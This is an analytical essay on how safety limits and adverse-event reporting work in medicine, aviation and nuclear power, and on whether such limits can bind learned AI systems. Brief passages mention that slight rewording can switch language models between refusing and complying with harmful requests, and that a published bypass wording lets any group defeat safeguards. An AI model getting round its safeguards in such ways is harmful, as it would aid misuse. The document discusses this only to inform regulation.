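# Enforceable safety limits and adverse-event reporting for learned decision systems

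## What makes a safety rule enforceable

A safety limit is a value that an operator must not let a measured quantity cross, together with the action the operator must take if it does. Adverse-event reporting means telling an authority about harm that occurs during or after the use of a product. Medicine, nuclear power, aviation and finance rely on both kinds of rule. For example, reactor operators must act when certain readings leave their permitted range, and drug companies must notify the regulator when patients fall seriously ill.

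These rules were developed for things that people had specified in advance, such as a valve, a tablet or a flight-control program written line by line. A learned decision system follows a policy, which maps what the system observes to what it does and is fitted to data rather than written by hand. Self-driving cars, tools that rank job applicants and chatbots that answer questions about a rash all have policies. It is not obvious that a numeric limit can bind a policy as it binds a reactor.

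### A controller that doses insulin

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it in doses that vary with meals, exercise and sleep. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) puts their number at more than 9.5 million. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes and kidneys over years. Too much causes low glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can make the patient confused or unconscious within hours. Many patients now wear a continuous glucose monitor, which takes a reading every few minutes, and a pump that delivers the insulin. The controller is the software that uses the readings to set the pump's doses. In a learned controller, the policy chooses each dose based on recent readings, past doses and meals.

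In *Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation* (Battelino, Danne and colleagues, 2019), an international panel of clinicians, researchers and patients recommended that, to limit hypoglycaemia, most adults with diabetes spend less than 1% of the time, or under 15 minutes a day, below 54 mg/dL (3.0 mmol/L). The panel advised judging this on 14 days of data, with the sensor active for at least 70% of the period. A sensor that reads every five minutes without a break gives 4,032 readings in 14 days, so a patient can have at most 40 readings below 54 mg/dL and still meet the target.

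The choice of 54 has a physiological basis. According to *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose*, symptoms and impaired thinking begin at about that level, and a reading that low is unequivocal hypoglycaemia even in someone without diabetes. *Glucose concentrations of less than 3.0 mmol/l* (2016), a joint statement of the American and European diabetes associations, notes that symptoms start at higher glucose levels in patients with poorly controlled diabetes and at lower levels in those with tightly controlled diabetes. The 2019 panel set a stricter limit for older and high-risk patients, allowing less than 1% of the time below 70.

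### Limits, targets and objectives

Battelino and colleagues call these figures targets and say that clinicians must adapt them to the individual. A target is a value to aim at, and missing it breaks no rule. In the RESCUE-pediatrics study, published as *Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring*, 35% of the children met the under-1% target at the start and 46% met it after two years, so more than half still missed it.

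A regulator could turn the target of keeping fewer than 1% of readings below 54 mg/dL into a limit, without changing the number, by requiring a specific response when the controller misses it. The rule might say that if 1% or more of readings in any 14-day period fall below 54 mg/dL, the clinic must move the patient to another form of dosing and the manufacturer must find the cause before the controller runs again.

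A guideline is weaker than an enforceable rule because it only recommends an action, and a clinician may depart from it for good reason. An alarm only signals that a limit has been crossed. When a glucose monitor beeps at 70 mg/dL, the patient may eat something or sleep through it.

With learned systems, the more serious mistake is to confuse a limit with an objective, the quantity the system tries to maximise. Suppose one controller keeps glucose in the recommended range of 70 to 180 mg/dL for 80% of the time but lets it fall below 54 mg/dL for 3% of the time, while another keeps it in range for 72% of the time and lets it fall below 54 for only 0.5%. A developer who trains only for time in range will prefer the first controller, even though the limit on time below 54 rules it out. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*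 points out that most existing learning methods for insulin dosing optimise overall glucose and have no explicit mechanism to restrain dangerous doses. The 2019 panel's clinical advice is to reduce time below range first and work on the rest afterwards, which gives low glucose the priority that a limit would.

Operators usually leave a margin by acting before they reach the limit. The simulator in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rejects any one-off insulin dose when the sensor reads under 70 mg/dL, which leaves a margin of 16 mg/dL above the 54 mg/dL limit.

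### Why regulators need reports as well

A regulator sets a safety limit before harm occurs, while an adverse-event report comes afterwards. An adverse event is a harmful occurrence during or after the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it, though legal definitions differ between industries. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Two drug disasters show why neither limits nor reports are enough alone.

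In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved sulfanilamide, an effective drug against streptococcal infections, in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, which no law required. The first of 633 shipments went out in early September. Doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association on 11 October, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) heard of them from a New York physician three days later. The FDA then sent almost all of its 239 field staff to find the bottles. The search recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons the company had made, and those six gallons killed more than 100 people.

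The deaths from Massengill's elixir were reported quickly, but reporting could not help the people who had already died. A few simple animal tests before sale would have shown that the product was poisonous. The FDA could seize it only because "elixir" implied alcohol and the mixture contained none. Ballentine notes that if Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no charge to bring. Congress passed a new drug law the next year.

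Thalidomide caused a harm that nobody had thought to look for. The drug, a sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness, went on sale in Germany in 1956 and spread to more than 50 countries. According to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, the first German cases of phocomelia, a rare limb malformation, appeared in 1959, and the link to the drug was published in 1961. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* describes a letter to *The Lancet* that year in which the Australian obstetrician William McBride reported malformations in up to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug in pregnancy, compared with about 1.5% of babies normally. By then it was too late for most of the estimated 12,000 infants the drug harmed.

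The United States avoided most of the harm from thalidomide because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety data inadequate and refused approval. But the company had already given the drug to 1,200 American physicians without the agency's knowledge, and FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* counts 17 births of deformed infants. Before 1962, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after filing if the agency did not object. The 1962 amendments required the agency to approve a drug before sale and manufacturers to record adverse events and report them promptly. Britain set up its own reporting system, the Yellow Card Scheme, in 1964, according to MHRA's *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*.

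Adverse-event reports are still needed even when products are tested before sale. *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* observes that over forty years the scheme revealed unexpected effects from drugs that had passed careful evaluation. Some rare effects appear only after prolonged monitoring. For the insulin controller, a limit on time below 54 mg/dL would not catch a policy that gives too little insulin to patients who start a course of steroids, but a series of hospital reports might. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for general-purpose AI, many of whose risks depend on context and may appear only in use.

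### Five conditions

A limit can exist on paper and bind nobody. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2002), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, reporting on a workshop of US regulators and academics, concluded that rules about outcomes depend on an agency's ability to "specify, measure, and monitor performance". Smokestack emissions suit such rules, because a device in the chimney can record them continuously. Reactor meltdowns suit them badly, because they are so rare that a regulator has to predict performance and cannot observe it. A limit with a required response and a penalty demands somewhat more, and the argument for calling one enforceable needs five premises:

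1. The harm depends on a quantity that someone can measure.
2. Someone can justify a particular number for that quantity.
3. Someone detects a crossing in time to act on it.
4. A crossing triggers a duty, and whoever bears the duty has the power to carry it out.
5. An outsider can check compliance and penalise failure.

A limit is enforceable if all five conditions hold, but none of them can make up for the absence of another. In 1937, for example, a laboratory could easily have measured the toxicity of Massengill's elixir, but no finding would have obliged the company to keep it off the market.

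A road speed limit meets all five conditions fairly comfortably. Speed is measurable, and harm rises with it. The World Health Organization's *Road traffic injuries* reports that each 1% increase in mean speed brings a 4% increase in the risk of a fatal crash. The exact limit is harder to justify because the risk rises smoothly. WHO's *Managing speed* puts the risk of dying at 20% at 50 km/h and 60% at 80 km/h, which is a good reason for a town to choose a limit of 50 over 80, but not 50 over 48. Authorities also weigh travel time, and the World Bank's *Guide for Safe Speeds* finds that legal limits are often higher than the speeds it recommends as safe. A limit can therefore be defensible without being the safest one available. The remaining conditions are easy to meet. A camera detects speeding at once, the driver can brake, and the police can measure a car's speed from the roadside without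 the driver's cooperation and then issue a fine.

The five conditions determine whether an authority can enforce a limit, but they do not guarantee enforcement or compliance. The World Bank guide also finds that compliance with speed limits is often low.

### Where learned systems might fail

The insulin controller has a measurable quantity closely linked to harm, but many learned systems have nothing comparable. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that medical scan analysis has objective performance measures that a regulator could adopt, but that most human activities have no generally agreed measure. Finding a measure is harder still when one system has many uses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) attributes harms to general-purpose systems including a $25.6 million financial scam and the accidental deletion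 of a company's code, and it is hard to think of one quantity that would track both.

Even where a measure exists, regulators have mostly not set a numerical limit. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, find that no major AI framework defines acceptable risk quantitatively or provides a way to verify it. They contrast this with aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may have a failure probability of at most one in a billion per hour. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models above 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, but this threshold does not measure harm. A single limit for all AI may be the wrong goal. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that general standards cannot define thresholds that are meaningful across sectors, and that these should be left to standards for particular uses,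 such as clinical decision support.

Detection is harder because nobody can tell what a learned policy will do by reading it. Testers have to run it, and their results may not hold if the conditions of use differ from those of testing, a problem researchers call distribution shift. For example, a controller that behaves well on simulated adults may misdose a child. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which minor rewording that kept the meaning switched leading language models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) concludes that scores on safety tests do not indicate how a model will perform after deployment. If that is right, a regulator cannot treat them like crash tests. Retraining also makes detection harder, because a manufacturer can change the policy after an inspector has tested it, while the pump looks the same. Monitoring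 in use avoids some of these problems, since the patient's sensor measures glucose the same way whichever policy chose the dose, but a limit on the share of low readings over 14 days only reveals a violation after those readings have occurred.

Someone must also be able to act when a rule is broken. An engineer who finds a dosing error in handwritten code can correct the faulty line. In a learned policy, the error may be spread across thousands or billions of fitted numbers, and retraining to remove it can also change doses that were right. Switching the controller off is always possible, but a patient with type 1 diabetes still needs insulin. A separate check on each dose may work better. The controller in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* reduces or rejects doses that a forecast links to hypoglycaemia, and in simulation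 it cut the risk by more than 60% relative to the comparison controllers. The developer of a general-purpose model may not have the power to respond. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a company that has released a model for download may be poorly placed even to track the model's effects.

Providers under the AI Act largely certify themselves, according to legal scholarship reviewed by Levy and Perl. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs. A statistical test would then put an upper bound on the failure rate without access to the system's internals, which would help auditors when the manufacturer withholds the code. However, the bound depends on how well the sampled inputs represent those the system receives in use, so distribution shift is again a problem.

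Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, call fixed regulatory barriers unrealistic for AI and would have regulators oversee how firms manage their risks. Their reason, as summarized in *The Future of AI Regulation* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2025), is that AI is too varied. This objection is strong against a limit meant to cover every use of a general-purpose model, but much weaker against a limit on a single-purpose device with a sensor that already records the relevant number. Even then, a regulator would need evidence that the limit holds for patients whom the developers never tested.

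## How a safety limit gets its number

The second condition for an enforceable limit is a number that someone can justify. For the insulin controller, the number can come from physiology, because thinking becomes impaired when blood glucose falls to about 54 mg/dL. Few hazards have such a clear threshold. For the rest, regulators use animal experiments, small trials or accident records, and the number always depends partly on a decision about how much risk to accept.

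### Doses that cause no visible harm

Toxicologists give groups of animals different doses of a chemical and look for damage. The highest dose at which they find none is the no-observed-adverse-effect level. Suppose rats receive 3, 10 or 30 mg per kilogram of body weight each day, and only those on 30 develop liver damage. The no-effect level is then 10 mg/kg/day. To get a limit for people, the regulator divides by 10 because humans may be more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because some humans are more sensitive than others:

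10 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.1 mg/kg/day

An adult weighing 70 kg could therefore take in 7 mg a day. Toxicologists call the divisors uncertainty factors.

Two FDA scientists, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, proposed the hundredfold margin in 1954, largely as a rule of thumb. Toxicologists have since split the tenfold factor for differences between species into 4, for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical, and 2.5, for how tissues react to it. Data on a particular chemical can replace either default. If studies show that humans clear the chemical as rats do, the 4 becomes 1 and the limit rises to 0.4 mg/kg/day.

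A poor study can set the no-effect level too high. Suppose a dose harms 10% of rats. The chance that no rat shows harm is 35% in a group of 10 (0.9<sup>10</sup>), but 0.5% in a group of 50. A company that tests fewer animals is therefore more likely to miss the harm and end up with a looser limit.

The benchmark-dose method, which the statistician Kenny Crump proposed in 1984, removes this advantage. The toxicologist fits a curve to the results at all doses, chooses a small increase in harm, often 10%, and finds the dose that would cause it. In one simple curve, the share of animals that a dose *d* harms is 1 − e<sup>−*bd*</sup>, where *b* is a number fitted to the data. The share reaches 10% when *d* = 0.105 ÷ *b*. If the best estimate of *b* is 0.007, the benchmark dose is 15 mg/kg/day. But the data may also fit a *b* as high as 0.013, which would lower the dose to 8.1. The regulator divides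 this lower figure by 100 to get a limit of 0.081 mg/kg/day. A smaller study leaves more uncertainty about *b*, which usually makes the limit stricter and so gives the company a reason to collect better data.

### Raising the dose in cancer trials

The first trial of a cancer drug in people usually looks for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. Many trials have used the 3+3 rule, in which doctors give a dose to three patients and watch for severe side effects they listed in advance. If no patient has one, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one patient does, three more get the same dose, and the doctors go higher only if none of those three has one. Otherwise they stop and choose a lower dose.

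Under this rule, doctors test each dose on at most six patients, which is too few to estimate its risk reliably. Suppose a dose causes severe side effects in 30% of patients. The chance that none of the first three is affected is 0.7<sup>3</sup> = 0.343. The chance that exactly one of the first three is affected and none of the next three is 3 × 0.3 × 0.7<sup>2</sup> × 0.7<sup>3</sup> = 0.151. The total is 0.494, so the doctors will move past this dose about 49% of the time. They will move past a dose that harms half of all patients 17% of the time. The rule also errs in the other direction, since they will stop 29% of the time at a dose that harms only 20%.

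The 3+3 rule does not require doctors to state what rate of severe side effects they would accept. The continual reassessment method, which John O'Quigley and colleagues published in 1990, does. Doctors choose a target rate, such as 25%, update a dose-toxicity curve as results come in, and give the next patient the dose whose predicted rate is closest to the target. The result depends on the assumed curve, but other people can see the target and dispute it.

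A company that releases a learned system in stages could repeat the mistake. If it tried a new version of the insulin controller on three patients and expanded the release whenever none had a severe low, it would have about a one-in-three chance of approving a version that causes severe lows in 30% of patients.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators could not find a safe dose of system failure, so they began with the accident record. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the method to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that 10% of them came from the aircraft's systems. It reasoned that systems in a new design should do no worse:

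1 in 1,000,000 × 10% = 1 in 10,000,000 per hour

Checking this total would have meant analysing every system on the aircraft together. To avoid that, the regulator assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 system failures that could be catastrophic and gave each an equal share:

1 in 10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per hour

*System Design and Analysis*, an older guide from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, says that the figure of 100 failure conditions was assumed "arbitrarily". If an aircraft instead had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, together they would cause one accident per million hours, the same rate the British regulator had counted from all causes.

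Less serious failures may happen more often. The FAA grades them by their effects:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
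| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

A manufacturer cannot satisfy the FAA with a calculation alone. The agency does not allow a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and it does not accept a low calculated probability if experience shows that the event can happen. It also restricts the numerical limits to "statistically controllable" hazards and says they are not goals for the accident rate. The FAA has kept these limits since the 1970s because the aircraft certified with them have had an acceptable safety record.

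That record supports the billion-hour figure better than the original derivation does, but it only covers the kinds of aircraft that produced it. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, Europe's regulator plans to apply the same figure to electric air taxis that carry passengers over crowded areas. Nobody has decades of service data on air taxis, and they may well have more or fewer than 100 ways to fail catastrophically.

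### Radiation and acceptable risk

Regulators generally assume that the risk of cancer from radiation rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe threshold. This is called the linear no-threshold model, and it is very hard to test at low doses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) points out that about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, so a study can hardly detect the few extra deaths that a very small dose might cause. If the model is right, any limit above zero allows some deaths, and the regulator has to decide how many are acceptable.

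The US radiation limit for workers is 5 rem a year (50 millisieverts). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set it in 1991 so that a worker's risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in other industries. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent expert body, was then recommending an average of 2 rem a year over five years. Both bodies accepted the linear model, but the NRC declined to adopt the lower limit, citing its regulatory experience.

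US rules also require licensees to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) below the limit. A common estimate is that a dose of one sievert, or 100 rem, adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer. At that rate, a worker who received the full 5 rem in a year would add about 0.25 percentage points, or 1 in 400, to their risk. The average American worker's chance of being killed on the job is well below 1 in 10,000 a year. The comparison with other industries therefore depends on ALARA keeping most workers' doses far below the limit.

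President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 told the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* notes that the order called the model "flawed". In July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove ALARA from its rules but kept a linear model as the best available basis for them. It had considered fixed limits below which nobody would need to take further precautions, but found that the evidence did not support them. It cited an analysis concluding that a threshold for cancer, if one exists, would be no higher than 1 rem, well below the existing limit for workers.

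The NRC complains that under ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), nobody knows when to stop reducing doses. Plants differ widely in what they spend to avoid a given dose, and the agency says inspectors can enforce the principle inconsistently. One remedy is to set a price on avoided dose. The NRC already has one in NUREG-1530, which values each person-rem avoided at $5,200, though the agency says plants' own benchmarks are generally much higher. Shielding that spares ten workers 0.1 rem each avoids one person-rem, so at the NRC's price it would be worth buying for $5,000 but not for $50,000. If each rem carries a 0.05% risk of death, that price works out to about $10 million per death avoided. Some people will find that figure too low, but it gives them something specific to dispute, unlike the word "reasonably".

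In place of ALARA, the NRC proposes a "graded approach", under which licensees must take stricter precautions as doses pass set levels below the limit. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the agency has confirmed the science behind ALARA while abandoning the principle. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, raises the concern that doses could rise towards the limits. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the standards for workers and the public "are not changing". This is true of the basic limits, but the proposal would also let licensees apply for higher public limits case by case and let some workers exceed the annual limit within a multi-year cap.

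The critics have a strong point about risk, since much of the protection came from the margin between actual doses and the limit. But the NRC's point about enforcement is also reasonable, because an outsider can check a fixed dose level more easily than a judgement of what was reasonable. Which point matters more will depend on how high the new levels are set, which the agency would largely leave to guidance.

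The dispute was still open in late 2026. In March, NRC officials expected to meet the executive order's 23 November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By 1 September, however, Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed the final radiation rule for 17 February 2027. NRC licensees must still follow ALARA until a final rule takes effect. The Department of Energy, which has its own radiation rules, dropped ALARA in January 2026 without directly replacing it, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

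### Thresholds for advanced AI

A regulator can justify a number most easily when a learned system takes over a job whose harms people already understand. The insulin controller's limit comes from medicine, because low glucose is equally dangerous whether a doctor or a learned policy sets the dose. For a driverless car, a regulator could start from the crash rate of human drivers, much as the British started from the accident rate of existing aircraft.

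General-purpose AI has no such starting point, so an authority that followed Levy and Perl's proposal and set an acceptable failure probability would need some way to choose it. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung discuss how in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold, in their sense, is a direct limit on risk. For example, the limit might be that a model must not raise the probability of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold instead describes something a model can do that would make it too dangerous without further safeguards. They think risk thresholds are better founded but harder to evaluate reliably. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and for now to rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions.

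Developers' own safety frameworks have mostly used capability thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. One of its thresholds for biological weapons was whether a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. The framework gave a size for the harm but no maximum probability, whereas the aviation table gives both. The word "meaningful" also leaves a lot to judgement, as "reasonably" does in radiation protection.

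Some of the thresholds contain numbers. OpenAI's highest threshold for AI that improves itself could be met by a model that produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold of two years' progress in one year, based on the average pace from 2018 to 2024. Anyone with the right records could try to check these figures. But they measure the speed of research, and neither company derived its figure from an estimate of how many people faster research might harm, so they are closer to the EU's computing threshold than to a dose limit.

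Bommasani and colleagues describe thresholds based on computing power or number of users as imperfect but necessary, and recommend that governments be ready to replace both the measure and the number. This makes sense for deciding which companies a law should cover, but a safety limit whose measure changed every few years would never build up a service record like the one that now supports aviation's figure.

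### Numbers for events nobody has seen

The main objection to numerical risk limits for advanced AI is that there is nothing to calculate them from, so a precise-looking limit might be only a guess. Toxicologists have dose-response curves, and Concorde's regulators had an accident record from aircraft that changed slowly. AI developers replace their models every few months, and the worst harms people fear from them have not happened.

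Defenders of numerical limits can reply that aviation and nuclear regulators also set numbers for events they have never observed. A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can test a single aircraft for that long. Engineers instead calculate the probability of such an event from the failure rates of individual components, which fail often enough to measure. In an example from the FAA, one component fails at a rate of 2 per 100,000 hours, so the probability that it fails during a 2.5-hour flight is 5 in 100,000. A second component fails once per million hours, but the failure can go unnoticed until the next check. Checks are 10 hours apart, so the probability that it has already failed is about 1 in 100,000. If the failures are independent, the probability of both on one flight is 5 in 10 billion.

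The FAA still rejects this combination. Once the hidden failure has occurred, a failure of the first component alone would cause a catastrophe, and that component fails at twice the rate the agency allows in that situation. The extra test protects against the possibility that the multiplication underestimated the risk.

Nuclear engineers do something similar when they estimate how often a reactor core will be damaged. They multiply the frequency of an initial fault, such as a loss of outside power, by the probabilities that each backup will fail. The NRC's usual benchmark is one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2011, accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had badly damaged five cores in roughly 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 3,000. The comparison is loose because the US benchmark never applied to the Soviet and Japanese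 plants. Even for pumps and generators, the method can go wrong if it treats failures as independent. At Fukushima, a single tsunami flooded backup generators at several reactors.

The reply works well for physical systems whose failure modes engineers know and can test separately, such as the motor and glucose sensor in an insulin pump. It is much weaker for the policy that chooses the dose. JAA says its probability method is not directly applicable to software, because nobody can work out how many errors remain after testing, or of what kind. Aviation's billion-hour figure is therefore a poor precedent for giving a learned policy a failure probability, since aviation regulators do not calculate one this way even for ordinary code. A learned policy does have the advantage that testers can run it on many thousands of cases and count its mistakes. But the resulting rate holds for similar cases,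 and engineers have no list of component failures from which to predict the rate elsewhere.

Misuse of a general-purpose model is harder still. Suppose an authority will accept at most 1 chance in 10,000 a year that a model enables an attack that kills thousands. Suppose also that ten groups a year seek its help, and that one in a hundred of those who get it would succeed. If *s* is the probability that the safeguards fail against any one group, the limit requires

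10 × *s* × 0.01 ≤ 0.0001

so *s* can be at most 1 in 1,000. That looks like a usable target for testers. But I have no way to know the other two inputs, and neither does anyone else. 

If a hundred groups try and one in ten would succeed, the safeguards must fail no more than once in 100,000 attempts, a target a hundred times stricter. The value of *s* can also change suddenly, because once one group publishes a wording that defeats the safeguards, every other group can use it.

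Regulators have other options when they cannot defend a probability. The FAA exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from its probability rules, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the odds, and instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. For complex systems and software, it accepts a disciplined development process, with stricter requirements where the possible consequences are worse. Developers' capability thresholds resemble this second approach, since a more dangerous capability calls for stronger safeguards. A regulator could enforce such a rule by checking whether the developer had done the required work, but that check alone would not show how often the model would cause harm.

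## What must happen when a limit is crossed

After setting a numerical limit, a regulator still has to say what the operator must do if it is crossed. US nuclear law is unusually explicit about this. The main rule, section 50.36 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Technical specifications*), requires every power reactor's licence to include operating limits and the response required when each is crossed. The operator proposes these limits and responses, and they become part of the licence once the NRC approves them.

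### Limits on a reactor

The limits come from the plant's safety analysis, in which engineers calculate how the reactor would behave in various accidents. NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual* gives the example of an analysis that assumes a coolant pressure of at most 1,325 pounds per square inch. The specifications must then limit the pressure to that value, because nobody has shown that the plant would be safe above it.

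In this rule, "safety limit" means only a limit on a physical quantity, such as pressure, that could damage one of the barriers holding in radioactive material if it went too high or too low. NRC's *Advanced Passive 1000 (AP1000) Generic Technical Specification Traveler (GTST)* (2014) gives the values for the AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor whose cooling system is designed for 2,485 psi above atmospheric pressure. The safety limit is 2,733.5 psi, or 110% of the design pressure, which is the most the engineering code allows during a brief surge. Before anyone loads fuel, the components must pass a test at 125% of the design pressure, about 3,106 psi, so a reactor that slightly exceeds its limit is unlikely to burst. Under an older plant's specifications, published by the NRC, operating beyond a safety limit may not be serious in itself but still requires a shutdown. An inspector has to show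 only that the reading crossed the limit, not that anyone was in danger.

Some safety limits apply to quantities that no instrument measures. If a nuclear fuel rod gives off too much heat, a film of steam forms around it, and the rod then overheats because steam carries heat away poorly. Operators of the AP1000 reactor must keep the ratio of the heat at which the film would form to the actual heat at 1.14 or higher. Engineers calculate this ratio from power, temperature and pressure, using a formula fitted to experiments. The limit is meant to give a 95% probability, at 95% confidence, that no film forms on the hottest rod.

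The rule requires a reactor's automatic protective equipment to be set so that it will "correct the abnormal situation before a safety limit is exceeded". For pressure, the equipment includes valves that release steam and a trip that shuts the reactor down. At some older Westinghouse plants, the valves must open within 3% of 2,485 psi, so they open by about 2,560 psi, below the safety limit of 2,735 psi. Engineers size the AP1000's valves by assuming that the plant suddenly loses both its electrical load and its feedwater, and that six other systems that could lower the pressure do not operate.

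Instruments also drift, so technicians set trip points more cautiously than the specifications require, as the NRC explains in its notes on one set of specifications. Some trip points change with the reactor's power. In another plant's specifications, also published by the NRC, the high-power trip can be at most 10% of rated power above the current level. The setting falls automatically when power falls, but an operator has to raise it by hand. Requiring a person to loosen a limit is sensible for any automatic protection, because a software fault is then less likely to loosen it unnoticed.

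The rule also sets minimum standards for equipment, called limiting conditions for operation. If a plant falls below one, the operator must shut the reactor down or take another action that the specifications permit. For example, the operators of a Westinghouse plant typically have 15 minutes to restore a failed pressure-relief valve. If they cannot, they must bring the reactor to hot shutdown within 12 hours. A catch-all condition covers situations for which the specifications give no instructions. Operators must also test equipment periodically to check that it still works, under what are called surveillance requirements. They have to time how long control rods take to enter the core, for instance, because worn parts can slow the rods.

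If the reactor crosses a safety limit anyway, the operator must do the following:

1. Shut the reactor down.
2. Notify the NRC.
3. Find the cause, decide how to prevent a recurrence, and record both.
4. Keep the reactor off until the NRC authorises a restart.

The fourth step applies only to safety limits. After a breach of a limiting condition, the operator can normally resume once the equipment meets the standard again.

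The AP1000 specifications add deadlines, and the required response depends on whether the reactor is running. If the pressure exceeds the limit while the reactor is running, the operators have an hour to bring it back within the limit and stop the nuclear reaction. If the reaction has already stopped, they have five minutes to reduce the pressure, because the vessel may be cooler and its steel more brittle. The specifications do not require them to cool the reactor further, since rapid cooling would put more stress on the steel.

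### When shutting down is dangerous

Section 50.36 has a different rule for plants that reprocess used nuclear fuel. If one crosses a safety limit, the operator must take the corrective action in its specifications or shut down the affected part of the process, "unless this action would further reduce the margin of safety". eCFR's *Technical safety requirements*, a similar rule for uranium enrichment plants, does not require a shutdown that would increase the risk to the public or to staff.

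A reprocessing plant dissolves fuel in acid and passes the liquid through a series of tanks, so stopping one step may cause radioactive liquid to build up in the step before it. Reactors have a clearer safe state, although they also need cooling after shutdown. The reactors running at Fukushima shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their cores melted after they lost cooling.

The exception makes sense, but it is harder to enforce than an unconditional duty. An operator who wants to keep running has a reason to argue that stopping would be dangerous, and usually knows the plant better than the inspector does. The reprocessing clause partly addresses this problem by requiring the operator to get the NRC's permission before restarting anything it has shut down, but the enrichment rule has no such requirement.

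Newer reactors may also face a less specific rule. The NRC published Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules, on 30 March (Federal Register, 2026). A summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), describes it as far more flexible than the older rules, which remain available. Many new designs do not use high-pressure water, so a rule written around the barriers in water-cooled reactors may not suit them. The Part 53 section on operating limits, *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components* (eCFR), requires the specifications to cap the amount of radioactive material that could escape and to set limits whose breach could disable a safety function.

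Part 53 still requires the operator to shut down or take a permitted action when equipment falls below its minimum standard. The same section does not specify what the operator must do after exceeding one of the other limits, and it does not require the NRC's permission to restart. Those duties would have to come from the plant's own specifications or from another rule. This flexibility is reasonable when the regulator reviews each plant's specifications closely. Copying it for AI would be riskier because few regulators have the staff to negotiate a separate response for every product.

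### Stopping a drug trial

Drug regulators cannot always say in advance which measurement should stop a trial. In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must send its plans to the FDA and wait 30 days. The FDA can impose a clinical hold, which delays a trial or suspends one under way. Large trials often also have a data monitoring board of independent experts who look at the results while the trial is running.

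| Reason for stopping | Who stops it | Evidence | Who can restart it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety limit | Operator, as the rule requires | A value beyond a fixed limit | NRC |
| Clinical hold | FDA | A judgement that the risk is unreasonable, or that there is too little information to assess it | FDA |
| Monitoring board's advice | Usually the company running the trial | A difference between patient groups, often judged against a preset boundary | The company, unless the FDA has also imposed a hold |

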